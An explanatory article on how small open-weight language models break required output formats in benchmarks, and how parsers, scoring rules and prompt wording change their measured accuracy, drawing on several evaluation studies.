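# Output-format failures in small open-weight language models, and how simpler prompts change their measured ability

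## How a model's text becomes a test score

A language model is a program that extends a passage of text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. To measure a model's ability, evaluators run it on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and a second program marks the results. The marking program is usually much less flexible than a human examiner. It finds an answer only where the instructions said to put it, and a correct answer anywhere else normally gets no credit. An output that lacks the form the prompt required is a format failure, whatever its content.

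### The models

An open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are available for anyone to download and run. "Small" here means up to roughly 10 billion parameters, but the limit is approximate because developers count parameters differently. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 family includes two small versions for phones and other portable devices, E2B and E4B, where the "E" stands for "effective" parameters. E4B has 4.5 billion effective parameters, or 8 billion including its embedding tables, which the model uses only for quick lookups. Models meant for local use can also be well above the limit. One example is Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, which was released on 4 December 2026, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

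The first stage of training produces a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token and has not been trained to do what a prompt says. After a quiz question, it may write the answer or four more questions, since quiz pages continue in both ways. Olmicro, a current example, is a suite of five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The American research institute Ai2 announced it in *Introducing Olmicro* on 30 November 2026, and also released the training data and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints so that researchers can study how abilities appear during training.

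Further training on requests and suitable replies turns a base model into an instruction-tuned one. According to the model card for *Granite-4.1-3B*, IBM trained Granite-4.1-3B-Base on a mixture of public instruction datasets and synthetic data, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to improve its chat, tool use and instruction following. Alibaba's Qwen family includes Qwen3.5-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model that its makers recommend for prototyping, task-specific fine-tuning and research. Qwen's 9-billion-parameter version has also been instruction-tuned.

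The distinction matters for testing because a format requirement is itself an instruction. Evaluators can partly avoid the problem by putting worked examples in the prompt, which makes the required format the natural way to continue the text. Sinha, Jain and Chadha (2024), in *Are Small Language Models Ready to Compete with Large Language Models*, tested base and instruction-tuned models with zero, two, four and eight such examples, both with and without a written task description.

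### One question, from prompt to mark

Suppose a benchmark contains the question "Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?" The options are A, oxygen; B, carbon dioxide; C, nitrogen; and D, helium. The answer key lists B.

The evaluator's software first builds a prompt containing the question, the four options and a format instruction. The instruction might tell the model to reply only with {"answer": "X"}, where X is one of the four letters. This notation is JSON, a common way of writing data so that programs can read it.

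The model then generates text, and the evaluator chooses how it picks each token. Under greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt gives the same output every time. Sampling picks tokens at random, so a model can answer the photosynthesis question in clean JSON on one run and in an ordinary sentence on the next. For Gemma 4, Google DeepMind recommends taking the 64 most probable tokens, dropping the least likely of those, and sampling from the rest. The evaluator also sets a maximum length, and a model still working when it reaches the limit is cut off before it gives its answer.

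Suppose the model writes, "It must be B, since plants take in carbon dioxide through their leaves." The text goes to the parser, the program that finds the answer in a model's output. A strict parser reads the whole output as JSON and looks up the entry named "answer". Here it fails at the first word, so it returns no answer to compare with the key. The software records a zero, although any person reading the sentence would have marked it right.

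A more lenient parser would have found this answer. It might use a regular expression, a pattern of characters to search for, to take the first capital letter from A to D that stands alone. That rule finds the B, but it also takes the A in "A plant needs carbon dioxide, so B" and marks a correct answer wrong. Every parser involves some trade-off between missing answers and misreading them. The valid rate, the share of outputs from which the parser can read an answer, therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the parser.

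When a model writes out its reasoning, software first has to separate the reasoning from the reply. The benchmark's own parser receives only the text left after that separation. The documentation for IBM's *Granite 4.2* names a custom program for separating the two, and notes that a built-in alternative also works but formats the reasoning less well.

An answer that the parser can read can still be marked wrong at the last step, when it is compared with the key. If the model writes {"answer": "B) carbon dioxide"}, the strict parser succeeds and passes on the string "B) carbon dioxide". Exact match, the simplest comparison rule, requires that string to be identical to "B", so the answer again scores zero.

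Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, measured how much accuracy is lost at each of these two points. They ran 36 open-weight instruction-tuned models on 15 benchmarks, with greedy decoding and a limit of 2,048 tokens, and told each model to end its output with "Final answer:" and the answer. A regular expression then extracted the text after those words. The software scored multiple-choice answers by exact match, answers about a passage by ROUGE-L (which measures overlap in wording), and mathematics answers with a tool that compares expressions. As a reference, the researchers had a large language model judge each output against the answer key, regardless of format. Eleven human annotators labelled 3,212 of the same outputs and agreed with that judge 97.5% of the time, so it is a decent substitute for a human examiner.

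Two small models in the mathematics results lost similar numbers of points at different stages of scoring. Meta's Llama-3 1B scored 11.9 percentage points lower under the regular expression than under the reference judge, and 11.1 of those points came from outputs that the parser could not read. Gemma-3 4B scored 11.8 points lower, but only 1.2 of those points came from parsing failures. It lost the other 10.6 in the comparison, after the parser had found an answer. Repairing the parser would therefore raise Llama's score substantially but barely change Gemma's.

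The matching step can also err in a model's favour. On multiple-choice questions, it added a net 1.7 points to Llama-3 1B's score because it marked more wrong answers as correct than correct answers as wrong.

### Scoring without generated text

The parser can be left out altogether. Before a model writes anything it has already assigned a probability to every possible next token, and for an open-weight model the evaluator can simply read these numbers off. In log-probability scoring the software places each permitted answer after the prompt, looks up how probable the model makes it, and takes the most probable one as the model's choice. For an answer made of several tokens t₁, t₂, …, tₙ the quantity is

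log P(answer | prompt) = Σ log P(tᵢ | prompt, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

that is, the sum of the logarithms of each token's probability, given everything before it. Where the answers are single letters, the sum has one term. Where they are whole phrases, longer answers tend to come out lower merely because they have more terms, and evaluators often divide by the length to compensate.

The two methods can score the photosynthesis question differently even though the model's parameters and its knowledge of plants are the same. For example, after the prompt the model might give the letter A a probability of 0.02, B 0.12, C 0.03 and D 0.01. The remaining 0.82 is spread over the rest of the vocabulary, which in Gemma 4 has about 262,000 tokens, and the word "It" alone has 0.40. Log-probability scoring picks B, the most probable of the four letters, and marks the answer correct. Under greedy decoding, the model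 writes "It" and continues with "must be B", and the strict parser gives no credit.

This makes log-probability scoring attractive for base models, and for anyone who wants to keep formatting out of the result. Every question yields one of the permitted answers, so the valid rate is 100% by construction. The price is that the evaluator learns nothing about what the model would have written, which is what a user of the model would actually receive. In its usual form the method also leaves no room for working: the model has to commit to a letter at once, and on a problem that takes several steps of arithmetic that may hide an ability that written reasoning would bring out. (Constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the required format, has the model write its answer but removes most of its freedom to write it badly.)

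Evaluators sometimes choose between the two for other reasons. Sinha and colleagues wanted a single procedure for all their tasks, so they treated even classification, where the answer is one of a few fixed labels, as text generation. They then scored the outputs by similarity of meaning to a reference answer, which makes the comparison less strict but can give partial credit to a fluent wrong answer.

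### What the score is made of

Three measures combine whether a generated output is valid, meaning in the required format, and whether its answer is correct. The valid rate is the share of outputs that are valid, whether or not their answers are correct. Task accuracy is the share of questions the model answered correctly, regardless of format. Output accuracy is the share of outputs that are both valid and correct. A correct answer in the wrong format, such as "It must be B", counts toward task accuracy but not output accuracy.

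Whether an evaluator should use output accuracy or task accuracy depends on what the test is for. A company that feeds the model's output straight into other software needs output accuracy, because it can't use a right answer that the software cannot read. Someone who wants to know whether the model has learned any biology needs task accuracy. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues similarly regard keeping to a format as an important ability in its own right, but one that should not distort measurements of knowledge or mathematical reasoning.

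The reported score is often neither of these by name, just a percentage. It breaks down as

S = v × a + (1 − v) × c

where v is the valid rate, a is the accuracy among valid outputs, and c is the average credit the evaluator gives to an invalid one. The formula is only bookkeeping. Of every 100 outputs, 100v are valid and earn a each on average, and the other 100(1 − v) earn c each. In most benchmarks c is 0, and the score shrinks to v × a. With a strict parser and a fair comparison, that product is also the output accuracy.

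A hypothetical model X produces readable answers to 60 of 100 questions (v = 0.6) and gets 48 of those 60 right (a = 0.8), so its score is S = 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, or 48%. A second model, Y, follows the format every time (v = 1) and answers 48 of the 100 questions correctly (a = 0.48), so its score is 1 × 0.48, also 48%, and the two models would tie on a leaderboard.

What they can do may be very different. All of Y's answers are on the table, and provided the comparison with the key was fair, its task accuracy is 48%. X has left 40 answers that nobody has marked. Write h for the share of these that a human reader would accept. X's task accuracy is then

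T = v × a + (1 − v) × h = 0.48 + 0.4 × h

and it can lie anywhere from 48%, if every unread answer is wrong, to 88%, if every one is right.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Valid rate (v) | 60% | 100% |
| Accuracy among valid outputs (a) | 80% | 48% |
| Score if invalid outputs earn nothing (c = 0) | 48% | 48% |
| Score if invalid outputs earn the value of a random guess among four options (c = 0.25) | 58% | 48% |
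| Possible task accuracy (T) | 48% to 88% | 48% |

The score does not establish that h equals a, so it does not show that X is really an 80% model. Finding h requires examining the outputs or running another test. A model may well lose the format on the hard questions, where it rambles or runs out of space, and h would then be far below 0.8. It might instead drop the JSON when it has a good explanation to give, in which case h could be above 0.8. The choice of c also affects the comparison, since a rule that gives unreadable outputs the credit expected from guessing puts X ten points ahead of Y without any change in what either model wrote.

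A high valid rate doesn't guarantee that the rest of the score measures ability, either. Nearly all the marks Gemma-3 4B lost in mathematics would show up as a low a, because the parser read those answers and the comparison then rejected them. Someone who checked only the valid rate would have mistaken that model for a Y and underrated it by about ten points.

Published results seldom make it easy to work out v and a. Google DeepMind lists 60.0% for the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 E2B on MMLU Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects, but many different pairs of v and a could produce that score.

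If a model scores 48%, an evaluator can test whether the format is lowering the score by replacing the four options and the JSON with a yes-or-no question. If the score then jumps, the model may have been able to answer the original questions but not in the required format. But guessing alone can get half of yes-or-no questions right, so the jump may not reflect ability. With either prompt, the evaluator has to work out whether the score reflects the model's ability or the effect of the answer format.

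## What small models write instead of the required format, and how often

Format failures take a few recurring forms. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) used a program to categorize 1,126 failed outputs from nine hosted OpenAI and Anthropic models. The frequencies are a poor guide to small open-weight models, but the categories are more useful because small models make mostly the same mistakes.

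These examples use invented outputs, adapted to the photosynthesis question and its {"answer": "X"} format. I added empty lists and cut-off output because both are common in work on open-weight models.

| Failure | Invented output | Why the software gives no credit |
|---|---|---|
| Prose around the answer | Sure! Here you go: {"answer": "B"} | The text does not start with JSON |
| Code fence around the JSON | Three backticks and the word "json", then {"answer": "B"}, then three more backticks | The backticks are not JSON |
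| Wrong key | {"result": "B"} | There is no entry named "answer" |
| Label outside the allowed set | {"answer": "CO2"} | "CO2" is not one of the four letters |
| Repetition of the prompt | {"answer": "X"}, where X is one of the four letters | The model has copied the instruction |
| Empty list (if the prompt asks for a list of gases) | {"answers": []} | There is nothing to compare with the key |
| Cut-off output | Plants use light to turn water and carbon dioxide into sugar, so the gas that | The model reached the length limit before answering |

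A code fence is a pair of backtick lines that makes a chat window display the text between them as code. Fences accounted for 60.5% of the failures in Verma's collection. The prompts also set maximum lengths for text and a pattern for identifiers. Text that was too long made up another 23.4% of the failures, and identifiers that didn't match the pattern made up 11.2%.

One output can fail in more than one way. When Verma removed the backtick fences from the 681 outputs that had them, only 48.0% passed. Nearly all the others contained text over the length limit. The parser had not reported this originally because it stopped at the backticks.

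Small models make the same format errors in ordinary use. *Less Is More* (2026) describes a model in a mobile app that wrapped its JSON in code fences in most early calls, and still did so in roughly 20–30% of calls after the prompt explicitly ruled them out. It also translated the keys, writing "palabra" where the app expected "word". In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), a simple parser could read only 3 of 20 outputs from Llama-3.1-8B. The model had scattered JSON through formatted lists, answered in plain prose, or reached the 1,024-token limit. A better parser extracted something from all 20 outputs, which the paper counts as a 100% success rate, although a parser can't recover the part of a list cut off by the token limit.

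Most small models rarely break the required format when the answer is a single label. *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (2026) counted the outputs that its software could not match to a permitted label on three legal datasets. These made up 0.3% of outputs for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.4% for Llama-3.2-3B and close to zero for Qwen2.5-7B. For Nemotron-9B, the largest of these four, the share was 16.4% overall and 29.8% on one dataset.

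### Thirty-six models and one answer line

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues provide the widest set of counts. They tested 36 models from 11 families, ranging from 135 million to 70 billion parameters, on 15 benchmarks: six multiple-choice, four with questions about a passage, and five in mathematics. The prompts contained no worked examples, and the format was very undemanding, since a model could reason however it liked before the "Final answer:" line.

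The percentages below are the shares of outputs in which the parser did not find the required line. ARC-Challenge consists of multiple-choice school science questions, CoQA of questions about passages, GSM8K of arithmetic word problems, and MATH of harder competition problems.

| Model | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Pro | CoQA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 98.4 | 97.8 | 47.8 | 40.6 | 68.2 |
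| Qwen-3 0.6B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 34.5 |
| Llama-3 1B | 5.0 | 26.0 | 31.2 | 28.1 | 84.9 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 97.6 | 69.9 | 41.4 | 6.3 | 54.1 |
| Llama-3 3B | 8.1 | 47.4 | 34.6 | 1.3 | 20.2 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 8.9 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.1 | 16.1 | 6.4 | 1.2 | 18.5 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.0 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 6.3 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 25.4 | 92.1 |

Failure rates tend to fall as models get larger, but size is a weak predictor for any particular model. On ARC-Challenge, 29 of the 36 models failed less than 1% of the time. EuroLLM 1.7B failed on 97.6% of the questions, while Qwen-3 0.6B, about a third of its size, never failed. On MMLU-Pro, Llama-3 3B failed more often than the 1B model of the same family, and far more often than Gemma-3 4B.

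A model's failure rate also varies from test to test. EuroLLM 1.7B almost never produced the answer line on ARC-Challenge but almost always did on GSM8K. Llama-3 70B produced it every time on ARC-Challenge but left it out of 92.1% of its MATH outputs. On two sets of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, Llama-3 70B and Llama-3 1B both left it out every time.

Dividing the points a model lost to parsing in the study by its failure rate gives h, the share of unread outputs that contain a correct answer. For Llama-3 70B on MATH, h is 71.5 / 92.1, or about 78%, so the model had solved most of the problems for which its output went unread. For Llama-3 3B on MMLU-Pro, h is 14.0 / 47.4, or about 30%. On ARC-Challenge, it is 28.2 / 97.6, or about 29%, for EuroLLM 1.7B and 23% for SmolLM2 135M. Most ARC-Challenge questions have four options, so random guessing would get about 25%.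 A perfect parser would therefore raise these two models' scores from almost zero to roughly the level of chance.

Llama-3 1B gave a typical unread answer when asked what the ISA was in a passage about psychology. It correctly explained Identity Structure Analysis in one long sentence, then stopped without writing a "Final answer:" line.

Other correct answers were marked wrong when they were compared with the key. Falcon-3 7B solved a geometry problem and ended with the required line and the correct number, 45, but the comparison rejected the answer because the number was inside typesetting commands that draw a box around it. Errors like this can lower scores far more than missing answer lines do, as the averages for each type of task show. The last column gives the change in a model's rank among the 36 when the regular expression and its comparison rules replace the reference judge.

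| Model and type of task | Change in score (points) | From parsing | From matching | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 | down 13.3 |
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple-choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | down 17.6 |
| Llama-3 8B, multiple-choice | −23.3 | −0.9 | −22.3 | down 6.4 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, multiple-choice | −20.8 | 0.0 | −20.8 | down 2.8 |
| Llama-3 3B, multiple-choice | −13.1 | −8.5 | −4.6 | down 0.5 |
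| Gemma-3 4B, multiple-choice | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 | up 6.2 |
| Llama-3 1B, questions on a passage | −23.9 | −18.1 | −5.8 | down 1.2 |
| Gemma-3 4B, questions on a passage | −30.8 | 0.0 | −30.8 | down 1.5 |

Qwen-3 32B, one of the largest models in the study, nearly always wrote the answer line but lost almost a quarter of the available marks on multiple-choice questions. The regular expression accepts whatever follows "Final answer:", so an answer like "B) carbon dioxide" is parsed but then fails exact match. The prompt asked for the letter alone, so such an answer is strictly a format failure too, and the parse-failure rates in the earlier table understate how often models didn't follow their instructions. The extreme case is SmolLM2 1.7B on ARC-Easy, a set of easier science questions. The parser read every one of its outputs, but the exact-match comparison took 79.2 points off its score.

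All 36 models lost points on all four benchmarks that asked for the exact words from a passage, but these losses need a little more caution. ROUGE-L penalizes extra words, so a correct but long answer scores badly even if a reader would hardly call it a format failure.

The changes in rank matter to anyone choosing a model from a leaderboard. Gemma-3 4B rose six places on multiple-choice questions with almost no change in its own score, because the scores of models around it fell. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, Qwen-3 32B fell 26 places out of 36. Comparing these two models by their automatic scores would mainly have shown which one answers with only a letter.

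### JSON on request

There are more ways to get a JSON object wrong than a single closing line. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,319 GSM8K problems and 5,000 MATH problems. The models had to output a JSON object with two entries, "reasoning" and "answer". The paper's main measure is output accuracy, and it also reports task accuracy, which uses a second, more forgiving parser to look for the answer elsewhere when the JSON is invalid.

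The researchers compared five set-ups. One had no system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the question), and another had a short handwritten prompt asking for JSON. Two used constrained decoding, one with a handwritten prompt and one without, and were tested only on GSM8K. The last used AloLab, a program they built to rewrite the system prompt automatically.

| Output accuracy (%) | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
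|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, no system prompt | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K, short JSON prompt | 44.4 | 0.0 | 74.3 |
| GSM8K, constrained decoding | 52.5 | 15.3 | 32.8 |
| GSM8K, constrained decoding with a prompt | 19.6 | 22.9 | 46.9 |
| GSM8K, optimised prompt | 84.2 | 87.4 | 85.8 |
| MATH, no system prompt | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MATH, short JSON prompt | 8.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MATH, optimised prompt | 40.0 | 40.2 | 34.3 |

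The paper emphasizes the zero scores without a system prompt, contrasts them with task accuracy of up to 85% on GSM8K, and calls the result a systematic format failure. But the models in that set-up received only the problem, with no formatting instructions, so answering in ordinary text wasn't a failure to follow a format. The zeros show little more than that the models don't produce JSON without being asked.

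Gemma's zero with the short prompt is much more telling. This time the prompt did ask for a JSON object with the two entries, and Gemma wrote one for every GSM8K problem, but always inside a code fence. The strict parser rejected all 1,319 outputs because of the fence, while the forgiving parser extracted the correct answer from 88.4% of them. This also happens with larger models. GPT-4o, a much larger proprietary model, fenced its JSON under the same prompt and also scored 0%, with 95.7% task accuracy.

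The paper's task accuracies also need checking. Task accuracy is supposed to ignore format, but a program still has to find the answer, and it can miss it. Llama's task accuracy on MATH was 4.06% without a system prompt, but its output accuracy was 40.02% with the optimised prompt, so it could solve at least 40% of the problems when the prompt suited it. The better prompt may have improved the working a little, but advice on notation would not raise a model's ability from 4% to 40%, so the 4.06% cannot be a measure of what Llama could do.

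AloLab runs the current prompt on 150 or 350 practice problems. A much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then checks the outputs for recurring faults and rewrites the prompt. After three rewrites, AloLab keeps the version that did best on a separate set of problems. For Gemma, adding an instruction to write only a raw JSON object with no code blocks raised output accuracy on that separate set from 0% to about 80% in one step.

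Llama had a different problem on MATH. The short prompt suggested LaTeX, a typesetting notation that uses many backslashes, which have a special meaning in JSON. Only 47.4% of the outputs were valid. With AloLab's instruction to write fractions as "3/4" and square roots as "sqrt(5)", the valid rate rose to 77.9%. Backslashes may also have spoiled some answers in the outputs that did parse. A JSON parser reads the `\f` in `\frac`, the LaTeX command for a fraction, as a control character, so a damaged answer can reach the comparison without a parsing error.

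The improvement over the short prompt was statistically significant in 29 of 30 comparisons. It is less clear how much of the gain came from the optimiser. The researchers kept the short prompt simple and wrote it without looking at any outputs, so part of the gain reflects how poor that starting point was. A person who had read a few of Gemma's answers could have added the line about code blocks. Changing the parser to ignore the code fences might have worked as well. Gemma could then have scored up to 88.4% on GSM8K, slightly more than with the optimised prompt.

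The optimiser was also sometimes unreliable. In two of five runs on MATH, Qwen doubled its backslashes, which the parser could not recognise, and output accuracy was close to zero. With the weaker Claude 3 Haiku in place of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama's average on GSM8K fell from 84.2% to 61.0%, and three of five runs ended below 50%. Constrained decoding did worse than the optimised prompt for every model, partly because forcing the format can make the answers less accurate.

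### Longer outputs

Current models can usually write JSON that a parser accepts. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found invalid syntax in fewer than 2% of outputs for 19 of the 21 models it tested on text. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model above the small range, was one of the two exceptions, at 13.2%. In a long task, a model can write valid JSON and still get some of the keys wrong.

In *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026) had five models extract details such as sample sizes, variables and effect sizes from 52 scientific articles. In one setup, a model received all the articles from a field at once, and in the other it processed them one by one and then combined the results. Before repairing any outputs, they counted those that lacked a non-empty list under the key the prompt required.

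When given one article at a time, Qwen 3.5 9B broke the format in 65.4% of outputs, the 122-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 in 41.5%, and Gemma 4 31B in none. The paper concludes that compliance rises sharply with size within a family, but this is based on only two Qwen models. Family matters at least as much as size in these results, since the Gemma model did better than both Qwen models with about a quarter of the larger one's parameters.

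Almost all the Qwen failures were wrong keys, such as "result" or "data" in place of "answers". Qwen 9B used a wrong key in 240 of 390 outputs. When it received all the articles together, it never did so, and its failures (16.9% of outputs) were all empty lists. So the model could use the right key, and something about the first arrangement led it to use another. An empty list is harder to interpret because it has the right form. The model may have skipped the work, or looked and found nothing.

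The broken outputs often contained good information. After the researchers repaired them, Qwen 9B scored 80.7 out of 100 for sample sizes in the article-by-article arrangement, on a measure that penalises missing and incorrect items. GPT-5.4 scored 77.6, and MiniMax-M2.5, a 229-billion-parameter model that broke the format in only 3.1% of outputs, scored 18.4.

The choice of notation also matters. *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago, 2025) tested seven open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on 105 hospital notes, asking for the contents in JSON, XML or YAML. XML marks each item with an opening and a closing tag, and YAML relies on line breaks and indentation. The prompts asked for a code fence so that software could find the data. Code fences had reduced Gemma's score to zero in the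 mathematics tests, but here they were correct.

When the prompt asked for everything in the note, a standard parser could read 59.8% to 100% of the JSON outputs, depending on the model, 39.3% to 61.7% of the XML and 23.4% to 52.3% of the YAML. When the prompt asked for only one kind of information, such as medications, every model improved in every notation, except that Phi-4's JSON was already at 100%. The range rose to 94.4% to 100% for JSON and 75.1% to 97.8% for YAML. Narrowing the request helped much more than using a bigger model. Across all prompts and notations, the 3–4B models averaged 80.9% and the 14B models 90.3%. When asked for everything in JSON, Llama 3B produced more readable outputs than Llama 8B (73.8% against 59.8%). The study did not check whether the extracted facts were correct.

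Many of the errors came from the way doctors write. A blood pressure of 128/68 needs quotation marks in JSON, and models often left them out. In XML, they used tag names such as "24_hour_events", but XML tag names can't begin with a digit. In YAML, they copied the notes' placeholders for removed names, which contain asterisks, a special character in YAML.

Other outputs never ended. In 221 cases the software could not find a complete block of data, and in 218 of those the model had repeated a phrase such as "Hepatic dysfunction" over and over. Loops and similar breakdowns made up 45.5% of the failures on the narrower requests, compared with 2.4% on the open ones. Phi-4 was the only model with no such failures.

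Cut-off text is common in other medical work with long outputs. *templar* (2026), a project on standard templates for radiology reports, examined 409 outputs from models running on local machines. Even after its software removed code fences and written reasoning, 28.1% of the outputs could not be read as JSON, most of them because they were cut off. In a trial of five hosted Doubao Seed models, four produced unfinished JSON after 11,541 to 21,623 tokens, even though the researchers set no output limit of their own.

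## Why small models miss the format

A model that answers the photosynthesis question with a paragraph may be following a habit from its training. It may also be unable to match "carbon dioxide" to the letter B, or the evaluator may have sent the prompt in a format that wasn't in the model's training data. All of these can produce the same output, so reading outputs seldom shows which one is the cause. Researchers can get better evidence by changing one thing, such as the training data or a software setting, and checking whether the failures go away.

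### Habits from instruction tuning

Instruction tuning makes a model more likely to write replies like those it was tuned on. If most of those replies start with a full sentence, the model becomes likely to start any reply with a word such as "The" or "It". Telling it to give only a letter makes the letters more probable, but under greedy decoding it still starts with its usual word unless a letter becomes the most probable first token. Once it has written "The", it will most likely finish the sentence. This would also explain why Gemma puts code fences around JSON.

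*Steerable by Design* (2026) reports that early versions of MANCELLE-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, answered multiple-choice questions with paragraphs that contained the correct answer, although the prompt asked for the letter alone. Its developers added synthetic exercises in which the model is given several labelled sentences and has to reply with the label of the one quoted. These exercises teach the model both to reply briefly and to match text to letters, so even if they eliminated the failures, they would not show which skill the model had lacked. The appendix on the exercises gives no failure rates from before or after they were added.

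In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) tested models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, with and without an instruction to pick an option and respond with only its letter. Removing the instruction lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 32.5 percentage points, so a short instruction can override a model's default behaviour. But removing it raised the accuracy of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, by 10.0 and 14.6 points. Across 17 models, accuracy fell by an average of 5.7 points without the instruction, which was not statistically significant.

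### Later training that damages instruction following

Developers often train a finished model further on texts from one field. This training usually rewards the model only for predicting the next token in those texts. It does nothing to maintain the model's ability to follow instructions, so the parameters behind that ability can drift. Researchers call the resulting loss of ability catastrophic forgetting.

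BioMistral-7B may be an extreme case. Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues (2024), in *BioMistral*, made it from Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 by training on 3 billion tokens of medical research papers. Pator (2026), in *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, later gave it the medication records of 200 synthetic patients and asked for a JSON list of the drugs each patient was currently taking. Pator presented each record in four ways, from raw JSON to plain English, and scored the lists by

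F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of listed drugs that were correct and R is the share of the correct drugs that the model listed. BioMistral's F1 was 0 for every patient in all four presentations. Its sibling Mistral-7B averaged 0.91 with plain English records and 0.72 with raw JSON.

BioMistral produced 200 outputs for each presentation, of which 113 to 140 were garbled strings of tokens. In another 11 to 68, the model repeated its instructions instead of answering. A few outputs were empty or contained only a chatbot's greeting. Pator writes that none of the outputs contained a readable list, although the results table counts 9 of the 800 as readable.

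BioMistral's low score on PubMedQA, a medical test whose answers are yes, no and maybe, must partly have come from how the model handled the options. When Labrak and colleagues restricted models to the permitted answers, BioMistral scored 37.6% on PubMedQA and its parent scored 72.2%, even though BioMistral beat its parent on 8 of 10 medical tests. Compressing BioMistral's parameters to 4 bits raised its PubMedQA score to 61.7%, and compression cannot add medical knowledge.

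Pator blames catastrophic forgetting for the zeros. This plausibly explains the repeated instructions, but a model that has merely forgotten how to follow instructions should still write fluent text, as base models do. Garbled tokens in more than half of the outputs point to another fault, perhaps in the compressed model file or in how the software formatted the prompt. BioMistral's medical training used sequences of only 2,048 tokens, so long records might explain some of the failures, but the model also failed on a patient with just nine prescriptions.

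It is also unclear which sibling model BioMistral was compared with. Pator's paper identifies it as Mistral-7B v0.1, but the study's website, FHIR MedRecon, lists v0.3, which follows formats much better. Until someone gives the same prompts to BioMistral's actual parent, nobody can say how much of the gap the medical training caused.

### Matching an answer to its letter

To answer a lettered question, a model has to pick an option and then produce its letter, a step researchers call symbol binding. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) defined good binding as choosing the same text even when the options change order. On 500 science questions, worked examples in the prompt made models more consistent. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) looked at the last token before the answer and traced the choice of letter to components in the models' middle layers.

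Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. Probes are simple classifiers that try to read one fact from the numbers inside a model. Just after the last option in the prompt, a probe could identify the winning option's position in the list. When the researchers reassigned the letters but left the options in place, a probe for the new letter failed at that point and succeeded only near the end, where the prompt reads "Answer: (".

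A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so Wong and colleagues also intervened. They ran a model on two versions of a question and copied the part of its internal state that the probe reads from one run into the other. They then measured how much of the original preference for an answer came back:

restored share = (patched − altered) / (original − altered)

Each term is the model's raw score for the original answer letter in one of three runs: the run with the copied state, the run on the altered question, or the run on the original question. Copying the state just after the options restored almost none of the preference, while copying it at the final "(" restored all of it. However, in Llama, a separate signal that marks each option as right or wrong restored 87% when the researchers matched options by letter and nothing when they matched them by text. So letters already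 play some part while the model is reading the options.

These experiments make a good case that binding is a separate step and so could fail on its own, but they do not measure how often it fails in small models. A pure binding failure would also differ from most format failures, because the model would write a permitted letter that was wrong. This would lower accuracy among valid outputs without changing the valid rate. Even a model that answers "A" to nearly everything, as one did in *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026), produces valid outputs.

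### Sensitivity to labels and wording

A model that has learned a general rule for option labels should handle numbers, letters and Roman numerals equally well. Lim and Lim tested this on 20 instruction-tuned models with parameters compressed to 4 bits, scoring the outputs by exact match. The last column below gives the share of outputs that were permitted letters on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question.

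| Model | MMLU accuracy, numbers (%) | MMLU accuracy, letters (%) | MMLU accuracy, Roman numerals (%) | Valid letters, MMLU-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 37.7 | 5.5 | 0.4 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 62.7 | 13.1 | 21.3 | 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.8 | 70.4 | 67.9 | 84.7 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 57.7 | 55.9 | 53.7 | 90.2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 65.4 | 29.1 | 2.9 | 15.0 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 80.6 | 47.5 | 8.4 | 32.2 |
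| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 49.6 | 25.7 | 8.4 | 24.8 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 58.6 | 56.6 | 45.4 | 69.3 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 64.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Phi-3 14B | 63.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of all 20 | 63.1 | 42.2 | 32.6 | 51.2 |

Phi-3 is the clearest evidence that such scores may not measure knowledge. Both versions answered about 64% of the questions correctly when the options were labeled with numbers, and essentially none when they were labeled with letters.

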